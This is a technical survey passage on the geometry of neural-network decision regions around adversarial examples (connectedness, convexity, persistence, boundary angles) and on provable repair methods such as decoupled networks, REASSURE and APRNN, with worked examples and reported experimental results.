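Connectedness is a weaker condition. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for paths between images that CaffeNet, a classifier for photographs, assigns to the same class. They began with a straight line. If it left the class, they moved its midpoint to the nearest place they could find inside the class and repeated the process on the two halves. They used three kinds of pairs, with 1,000 of each:

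- two ordinary photographs
- an ordinary photograph, and a photograph from another class altered to get the same label
- an ordinary photograph, and random noise altered to get the same label.

They found a nearly straight path for every pair. If a method succeeds on 1,000 random pairs, it probably fails on less than 0.3 percent of all such pairs. Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, got a similar result with a different method and a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10. Straight lines joined 19 of their 25 pairs, and bent paths joined the other six. With so few pairs, the true failure rate could be as high as 11 percent.

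These results suggest that adversarial examples are connected to ordinary images that get the same label, rather than lying in small, isolated regions. But the connecting paths can run far from the clean image. Within a small ball around it, the wrongly labelled images may still form many separate regions that connect only outside the ball.

The regions are connected but not convex. A convex region contains every blend of its images, however many are blended. Fawzi and colleagues found that a random blend of two photographs from the same class stays in the class about 80 percent of the time, and that blends of five or more usually leave it. The 80 percent is a share of single blends. The share of segments that stay in the class from end to end can't be higher, because every blend on such a segment also stays in the class.

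It would be a mistake to apply the 80 percent to adversarial segments, which run in very different directions. In two CIFAR-10 networks, Fawzi and colleagues identified 200 directions in which the decision boundary curves strongly near many images. They then measured how much of a change's length lies in those directions:

| Kind of change | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| From one image to another | 0.10 | 0.09 |
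| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The value for random noise matches the expected value of 0.255, the square root of 200/3,072. Lines between two ordinary images lie mostly outside the sensitive directions, while adversarial segments lie disproportionately along them. A line from one bird to another may therefore stay in its class over a long distance, while a much shorter segment to an adversarial example leaves it.

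### Whether the ships form a star

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew a straight line between every pair of ship images in the CIFAR-10 test set that their network labelled correctly. The label stayed "ship" along the full length of 89 percent of the lines. Each image had such lines to at least 220 others, and chains of these lines connected all the images. They conclude that the region labelled "ship" is star-shaped.

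These findings don't show that the region is star-shaped. A star-shaped region has a centre that connects to every other point by a straight line inside the region, and no ship image was identified that connects to all the others this way. The findings would also fit a U-shaped region with tall arms. Points near the tops of the two arms connect only through a chain of lines that passes through the base. No point in the U has a direct line to both tops, so the U isn't star-shaped.

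High connectivity doesn't make a centre likely either. The test set contains 1,000 ships, and at 84 percent accuracy the network labelled perhaps 840 of them correctly. If each ship had an independent 89 percent chance of a direct line to any other, the chance that a given ship reached all 839 others would be about 10⁻⁴². The chances are certainly not independent, because a typical ship deep inside the region reaches more of the others than an unusual one near its edge. A central ship may therefore exist, and checking the existing results would show whether one does. Even then, the result would apply only to the test images, and the region contains infinitely many others.

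The network is also unusual. It has only two classes, its inputs are 200 numbers summarising each image, not the pixels themselves, and its neurons use a smooth function instead of the ReLU. In a network with a thousand classes, the region for "ship" has many more neighbours and could have a much more complicated shape.

### Random noise around the segment

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) added random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each blend and counted how often the label stayed the same. An image's persistence is the largest σ up to which at least 70 percent of its noisy copies keep its label.

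If the boundary were flat, only the noise perpendicular to it would matter, so an image at distance d would keep its label with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 0.7 when d/σ is about 0.52, which gives a persistence of about 1.9d. Along a segment, persistence would fall steadily to zero at the crossing and then rise at the same rate.

Bell and colleagues plotted persistence along the segment from a photograph of a goldfinch to an adversarial example that VGG16 labels as an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped sharply around the point where the segment crosses the decision boundary. They take the drop as a sign that the boundary curves in favour of the original class, because they would otherwise expect roughly the same persistence on both sides. But persistence normally falls to zero at the crossing even when the boundary is flat. Lower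 persistence on the adversarial side than on the original side, at the same distance from the boundary, would indicate curvature.

The averages suggest that the boundary is curved but don't prove it. For goldfinch photographs on VGG16, the mean persistence was 0.0146 for clean images and 0.0011 for adversarial examples, a factor of 13. On AlexNet the factor was about 3. A flat boundary could also produce a factor of 13 if the segment crossed it about 93% of the way from the clean image to the adversarial example, because the clean image would then be 13 times as far from the boundary. Curvature is more likely, since iterative attacks like the ones in this study often go well past the boundary, but the averages don't include the positions of the crossings.

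The pattern also depends on the network. In the three simplest MNIST networks, adversarial examples were more persistent than clean images, averaging 1.68 against 0.93 in one and 12.22 against 1.92 in another. Fooling these networks took such large changes that the altered images ended up deep inside the wrong class. In the convolutional networks with accuracy above 97 percent, adversarial examples were about 5 to 13 times less persistent than clean images.

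Bell and colleagues also found that noise often moves an adversarial example into a third class instead of back to the original one. This suggests that several classes often meet near an adversarial example. Noise would probably restore the original class more often if the adversarial region were a small dent in that class's region.

### The angle at the crossing

Bell and colleagues then measured the angle at which lines meet the decision boundary. They located a crossing, found many other boundary points very close to it, and fitted a flat surface to these points. Lines between two test images and lines from a test image to an adversarial example both tended to cross the boundary at a slant, though the lines to adversarial examples came closer to a right angle.

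From this and the persistence results, they conjecture that adversarial examples lie near parts of the boundary that are curved and that meet lines between ordinary images at small angles. In *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, Bell (2024) goes further and conjectures that slanted crossings indicate sharp corners in the regions, and that these corners lead to adversarial examples. The dissertation also describes shallow angles as especially common toward adversarial images, which conflicts with the paper's finding. Bell illustrates this with lines from a handwritten 4 to an ordinary 6 and to an adversarial one, so the difference may be due to the choice of example.

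Fawzi and colleagues point out that the smallest change that alters an image's label meets the boundary at a right angle, provided the boundary is smooth at that point. DeepFool looks for small changes, so its segments should cross the boundary at fairly steep angles. Adversarial segments therefore can't all graze the boundary, although the conjecture about lines between ordinary images could still be right.

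In a ReLU network, nobody needs to fit a surface to find the angle. Let F be the score of the correct class minus the score of the class that overtakes it, and let v = x' − x. The angle θ between the segment and the boundary satisfies

sin θ = |∇F · v| / (|∇F| · |v|).

The gradient ∇F is constant within a linear region, so ExactLine's pieces are enough to compute the angle θ between the segment and the boundary exactly at any crossing that isn't also a breakpoint. The angle helps in judging how close a verified segment is to the boundary. If the boundary is flat near the crossing, a point on the segment at distance t before the crossing is only t · sin θ from the boundary, or about a sixth of t when θ is 10 degrees.

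### Which shapes a set of segments can rule out

Sampling gives solid evidence against convexity, because one wrong label is enough to disprove it. The evidence for connectedness is weaker, because a path could leave the class between the points that Fawzi and colleagues sampled. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested points at small intervals along lines. They found that 11 percent of the lines certainly left the class, but a few of the others could have left it between the tested points.

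Even with exact results on every segment, finitely many segments can settle only some questions about the shape of a region in a space with hundreds of dimensions:

| Claim about a class's region | Can segments refute it? | Can segments prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| It is convex | Yes, one segment that leaves the region and returns | No |
| It is star-shaped with a given image as a centre | Yes, one segment from that image that leaves the region and returns | No |
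| It is star-shaped with an unknown centre | No | No |
| It is connected | No | No, only that certain images are connected |

Checking segments cannot prove any claim about the whole region, because the network could assign wrong labels in a narrow area anywhere off the segments. It also cannot show that the region is disconnected. Separating two images in a 784-dimensional space takes a 783-dimensional surface, and a path can always go around a finite number of segments.

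For a similar reason, segments can't refute the claim that the region has a centre at some unknown point. If image p is in the region and image q isn't, then q can't lie between p and a centre. This rules out every candidate on the ray that starts at q and points away from p. With whole segments in place of p and q, the excluded candidates form a set of at most three dimensions, so almost every point in the space is still a candidate.

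Gu and Borovykh also drew 25 lines between features in the last layer of their network, and all of them stayed in the class. If the step from these features to the scores is affine, this must happen whenever the network gives both endpoints the correct label, because the set of features for which one class scores highest is convex. The bends in the region then come entirely from the earlier layers.

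Checking segments can also prove that particular images are connected. For a ReLU network, ExactLine could check each straight part of the bent paths and turn the sampled result into a proof. For a smooth network like the one for ships, a limit on how fast the margin changes could do the same. If the margin changes by at most K per unit of distance and the tested points are h apart, a margin above K · h/2 at every tested point proves the label correct on the whole line. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest using such a limit to choose the spacing, but their purpose is to draw accurate plots, not to prove that a line stays in its class.

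## Changing a network so that the property holds

Training on points inside a segment, as Kim and colleagues did, makes wrong labels rarer but does not guarantee correct labels at the points between the training points. The repair method that Sotoudeh and Thakur published in 2021 takes a list of lines, each with its correct label, and computes new weights that give every point on those lines the correct label. The lines can run from 0 to 1 even if x' fools the original network, because only the repaired network has to label them correctly.

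### Two copies of the network

A weight in a ReLU network affects both the scores on each linear piece and where the pieces begin and end. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1) switches on at x = 1. If its weight rises from 1 to 2, it computes ReLU(2x − 1), which changes its output and moves its breakpoint to 0.5. A program that chose new weights by checking only the old breakpoints could therefore miss errors at the new ones. Finding suitable weights is NP-hard even if only one layer may change. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, an earlier method that used a complete verifier for this search could repair only three points on a small ACAS Xu network after running for days.

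A "decoupled" network consists of two copies of the original network. The activation copy runs normally and determines which neurons are on. The value copy computes the scores. Each neuron in the value copy passes on its input, whatever the sign, if the matching neuron in the activation copy is on, and outputs zero otherwise. If both copies have the original weights, the decoupled network gives exactly the original scores.

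The repair changes only one layer of the value copy. The breakpoints depend only on the activation copy, so they do not move. The scores also become affine functions of the change. For a fixed set of active neurons, each score is a sum of products of weights along paths through the network. Each path passes through the chosen layer at most once, so no product contains two changed weights.

Let Δ be the list of changes to the layer's weights and constants. At position p, the score of the correct class minus the score of another class j is then

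d_j(p) + g_j(p) · Δ,

where d_j(p) is the difference before the repair and g_j(p) lists how strongly each number in the layer affects it. The method finds the linear pieces as ExactLine does and requires this expression to be at least a small positive γ at both ends of every piece, for every wrong class. The repaired network is still affine on each piece, so by the endpoint rule these finitely many inequalities cover every blend on the line.

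All the inequalities are linear in Δ, so a linear program can find the smallest Δ that satisfies them. The user chooses whether to measure the size of Δ by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest single change.

### Repairing the two-pixel network

The two-pixel network from the earlier worked example has the margin

m = 1 − 4 · ReLU(s − 0.5) + 8 · ReLU(s − 1) − 8 · ReLU(s − 1.5), with s = x1 + x2.

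On the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the margin is negative from 0.375 to 0.625 and again from 0.875 to 1. Suppose we want it to be at least 0.2 everywhere. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the changes to the constants −0.5, −1 and −1.5 in the value copy. The table gives the margin at both ends of each piece:

| Piece | Margin at its start | Margin at its end | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
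| 0.25 to 0.5 | 1 − 4e₁ | −1 − 4e₁ | 2.2 and 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −1 − 4e₁ + 8e₂ | 1 − 4e₁ + 8e₂ | 0.2 and 2.2 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 − 4e₁ + 8e₂ − 8e₃ | −1 − 4e₁ + 8e₂ − 8e₃ | 2.2 and 0.2 |

The end of the second piece requires e₁ to be −0.3 or lower, and setting e₁ = −0.3 alone satisfies every other row. Changing the layer's weights as well does not make the total change smaller. Both pixels are 0.5 at that position, so changing a weight has half the effect of changing the constant by the same amount.

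The margin now jumps from 1 to 2.2 at position 0.25. Because neighbouring pieces no longer need to have the same value where they meet, Sotoudeh and Thakur impose the requirement twice at each breakpoint, once for each piece. In an ordinary network, the same change would have moved the breakpoint from 0.25 to 0.4 instead of causing a jump. The label would still have been correct on the whole segment, but the linear program could not have guaranteed this because it relies on fixed breakpoints.

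A repair can also make the network mislabel other images. One of the smallest repairs to this network's last layer adds 1.2 to the score of the correct class. This raises the margin by 1.2 everywhere on the segment, but it also raises that class's score on images of the other class.

### What it means when the program has no solution

If the linear program is infeasible, no change to that layer of the value copy can meet the requirements, but a change to another layer may. In the two-pixel network, all three neurons are off at the clean image, so no change to the first layer affects the margin there. If that margin were −1, the program for the first layer would be infeasible, but adding a constant in the last layer would meet the requirements.

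Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, a small photograph classifier, on 752 individual images from Natural Adversarial Examples, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks often mislabel. The researchers tried repairing each of ten layers separately. Seven had a solution, two provably had none, and the program timed out on the last.

An infeasible program doesn't rule out an ordinary network with the required labels either, because the network's breakpoints could move. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three inputs on one linear piece. The output should be at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3 and at most 0.5 at 3.5. The decoupled method fails because a straight line that meets the first and third requirements is at most 0.45 at 3. A network that bends between these inputs can meet all three.

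### The lines from clean to foggy digits

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their method on the lines described earlier, from clean MNIST digits to foggy copies. The network had three layers and 88,010 parameters and labelled only 20.0 percent of the foggy endpoints correctly. They repaired 10, 25, 50 or 100 lines at a time, changing either layer 2 or layer 3. They left out the first layer, which takes all 784 pixels as input and would have given the linear program far more unknowns.

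The 100 lines produced 16,024 points at which the label had to be correct. Each piece contributes its two ends, so an average line had about 80 pieces. The program needed nine inequalities at each point, one to rule out each wrong digit, or about 144,000 in total. It found a solution every time, so the repaired networks provably gave the correct label to every point on the listed lines.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned the network, which means continuing its ordinary training on a small set of new examples. The fine-tuning used as many points as the repair, sampled at random from the same lines. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 10,000 clean test digits and on the foggy versions of those digits:

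| Lines | Repair of layer 2: clean, foggy | Repair of layer 3: clean, foggy | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05: clean, foggy | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01: clean, foggy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.3, +30.7 | −5.7, +32.1 | −56.0, +4.2 | −8.3, +27.5 |
| 25 | −1.8, +35.5 | −5.5, +38.3 | −36.5, +22.4 | −3.8, +51.0 |
| 50 | −2.6, +38.3 | −5.9, +44.5 | −85.2, −8.2 | −4.7, +55.8 |
| 100 | −2.4, +42.9 | −5.9, +46.0 | −31.4, +37.7 | −3.2, +60.0 |

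With 100 lines, repairing layer 3 raised accuracy on the foggy test digits from 19.5 to 65.5 percent. Repairing layer 2 raised it slightly less but lowered accuracy on clean digits by only 2.4 points. The layer 3 repair took 18.4 seconds and the layer 2 repair took 655.7 seconds. Finding the linear pieces took one second in each case, and solving the linear program took most of the remaining time.

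Sotoudeh and Thakur emphasise how sensitive fine-tuning is to its settings, and the results at the higher learning rate support this. With 50 lines, the network fine-tuned at that rate never learned its training examples and did no better than chance. But fine-tuning at the lower rate took less than two seconds and beat the layer 3 repair on both clean and foggy digits in every test with 25 or more lines. With 100 lines, it lost 0.8 points more than the layer 2 repair on clean digits and gained 17 points more on foggy ones. The repair's clear advantages were its guarantee and its better results with 10 lines.

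Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee correct labels between the sampled points, but an exact check can be run afterwards. If the fine-tuned network has about as many linear pieces as the original, checking all 100 lines would take about a second. Sotoudeh and Thakur don't report such a check, so it is unknown whether the fine-tuned networks satisfied the property. A more conservative kind of fine-tuning changed only one layer and stopped when accuracy on held-out points began to fall. It lowered accuracy on clean digits by at most 1.9 percentage points, but it labelled only 56 to 71 percent of the repair points correctly.

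### How little the guarantee covers

The proof covers only the listed lines. The higher accuracy on other foggy digits was measured, and it may depend on fog looking much the same on every digit, so that one change to the weights helps with many images. An attack alters each image differently, so repairing the network on a hundred lines between images and their adversarial examples might help much less with the next line.

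A lookup program can make the segment property hold without correcting the network's labels on nearby images. Tao and colleagues tested one that stores the sets of inputs to be repaired and overrides the network's answer for any input in them. Such a program could store segments and return the correct label for every point on them, but an image even slightly off a segment would still get the network's original label. In their experiments, the lookup program did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, but it also did not improve accuracy on images similar to the repaired ones.

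The decoupled network may also mislabel images close to the segment. The earlier argument for a tube of correctly labelled images around a segment requires a limit on how fast the margin can change, and a network with jumps has no such limit. A small step off the segment may cross a boundary between linear pieces that the segment itself never crosses, and the linear program does not prevent the margin from dropping below zero beyond it.

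Attackers can also use FGSM and PGD to compute new adversarial examples against the repaired network, because it still has a gradient inside each linear piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not attack their repaired networks. The engineers could add each new segment to the list and repair again, but they would have to keep the old inequalities, or the new repair might undo the previous one. The breakpoints on the old segments would stay valid because the activation copy never changes. Repairing more segments would still not prove ball robustness, however many the engineers added.

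### Patching one linear region at a time

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object to the jumps in the scores and to the way changing a layer can affect images far from the region being repaired. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small patch network for each faulty linear region. The patch adds an affine correction inside the region and fades to zero just outside it, so the scores remain continuous.

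In one example, the output is ReLU(x1 + 2x2 − 1) + ReLU(2x1 − x2) and should not exceed 2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. It is too high only in part of the region where both ReLUs are on. Adding −0.5x1 − 0.5x2 to the output throughout that region keeps it within the limit. At (0.9, 0.9), the output drops from 2.6 to 1.7.

Patches can make a network much larger. Tao and colleagues calculate that each one adds 164,851 parameters to a digit network with about 90,000. If all 80 pieces of a fog line needed a patch, the patches would add about 13 million parameters. In one of their tests, patching 500 regions of a larger network increased it from 150,210 to 318 million parameters, and labelling a single image then took a minute. The patches did not improve accuracy on similar images.

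They also dispute that the method is sound. If two neighbouring regions have different requirements, the patches can interfere at the shared boundary and violate both requirements. All the pieces of a single segment require the same label, so this problem should arise only where segments from different classes come close together.

### Removing the breakpoints instead

Tao and colleagues' method, APRNN, produces an ordinary network with the same layers as the original. It changes the weights so that each input set in the list lies on a single linear piece. For a segment, every ReLU must be on at both ends or off at both ends, so that none switches in between. The margin then changes linearly along the segment, so if both ends are labelled correctly, every point between them is too.

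A small network with one input shows why the method first has to remove the breakpoints. Its output should lie between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3. When Tao and colleagues repaired the network only at the two ends of this interval, the outputs there were 0.35 and 0.4, but the output at 2 was 0.532. After they made the network linear on the whole interval, repairing it at the ends was enough to keep every output in range.

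To keep the problem linear, APRNN works through the network in stages, each time changing the weights of one layer and the constants of later layers. If it fails, a repair may still exist, because having no breakpoints is a stricter requirement than the segment property. In the two-pixel example, stopping all three neurons from switching requires first-layer changes totaling at least 2, compared with 0.3 for the decoupled repair. APRNN should work better on short segments to adversarial examples than on long fog lines, because the short segments probably have fewer breakpoints to remove.

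APRNN's running time grows with the number of corners of the input set, and a line segment has only two. When 16 pixels of a digit varied independently, the set had 65,536 corners and the repair took 3.7 hours. The full box around a digit, where every pixel varies, has far too many corners for this method. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, and APRNN repaired one in 102 seconds so that five safety properties hold for all valid inputs.

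In the experiment closest to the segment property, Tao and colleagues repaired a nine-layer network using five foggy images of the digit 8. They rotated each image to seven angles and required the label "8" for every blend of any number of the seven copies, including every point on the 21 line segments between pairs. The repair took 59 seconds and raised accuracy by 0.07 percentage points on clean digits and by 61 points on other foggy 8s at the same angles.

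APRNN also repaired VGG19, the network from the bell pepper experiments, on 50 individual foggy photographs. This took 32 minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.02 points. Repairing the network on lines would be much harder, because APRNN would have to stop VGG19's 15 million ReLUs from switching along each line.

### Repairing with bounds

A third approach, from Tao and Thakur's 2024 paper *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, computes bounds on the network's outputs that remain valid while the weights change. It needs neither linear pieces nor corners. Suppose an input lies between 1 and 2 and its weight w is unknown. Any number v with v ≥ w and v ≥ 2w is an upper bound on their product, whether w is positive or negative. Both conditions are linear in w. Similar conditions carry the bounds through the ReLUs and later layers, and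 the method uses a linear program to search for the smallest weight change that keeps the final bounds within the required limits.

In later layers the method normally changes only the constants, because multiplying unknown weights by unknown bounds would make the problem non-linear. It can also leave the early layers unchanged, which keeps the program manageable for large networks. The method bounds each neuron separately, which can make the bounds too wide, so an infeasible program again doesn't prove that no repair exists.

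Tao and Thakur took 423 cases of a network violating a property from the 2022 verification competition, and repaired each in at most 45 seconds. For comparison, they also built two methods that alternate between changing the network and running a verifier, until the verifier confirms the property. The method that changes the network by fine-tuning solved 185 of the cases within ten minutes each, and the one that uses APRNN solved 117.

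Their image experiments used balls. For CIFAR-10, they took a network with 17.2 million parameters and 50 foggy images that it mislabelled, and required the correct label for every image within half a brightness level per pixel of each one. The repair met all 50 requirements in 88 seconds, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79.2 to 75.3 percent. APRNN met only five of the requirements. These balls are so small that, if the foggy image has whole brightness levels, its ball contains no other image that a file can store exactly. The method also made BERT, a language model, robust to small changes in the numbers that represent a sentence's words.

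### Newer methods and lines to adversarial examples

More recent work extends repair to other requirements. Tao and Thakur (2025) impose conditions on a network's gradients in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, and tested this on photograph classifiers and the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses interval bounds to correct discriminatory outputs over a whole set of inputs around a given one.

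Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, address adversarial examples, but without a guarantee. Their program estimates which neurons contribute most to the errors, then tries changes to them and keeps those that lower the attack's success rate without reducing accuracy much. They measure success on individual images, so they don't check the labels of the points between an image and its adversarial example. They argue that methods based on solving constraints, such as the decoupled repair and APRNN, often scale poorly to larger networks.

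None of these studies repaired a network on lines that end in adversarial examples. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method could do so without modification, because its linear program doesn't depend on whether an endpoint comes from fog or from an attack. The program would probably be smaller than for fog, because the segments are shorter. It would be useful to run the same attack again on the repaired network. If the new adversarial examples were no further from the clean images than the old ones, the repair would have fixed the listed segments without making the network harder to fool.
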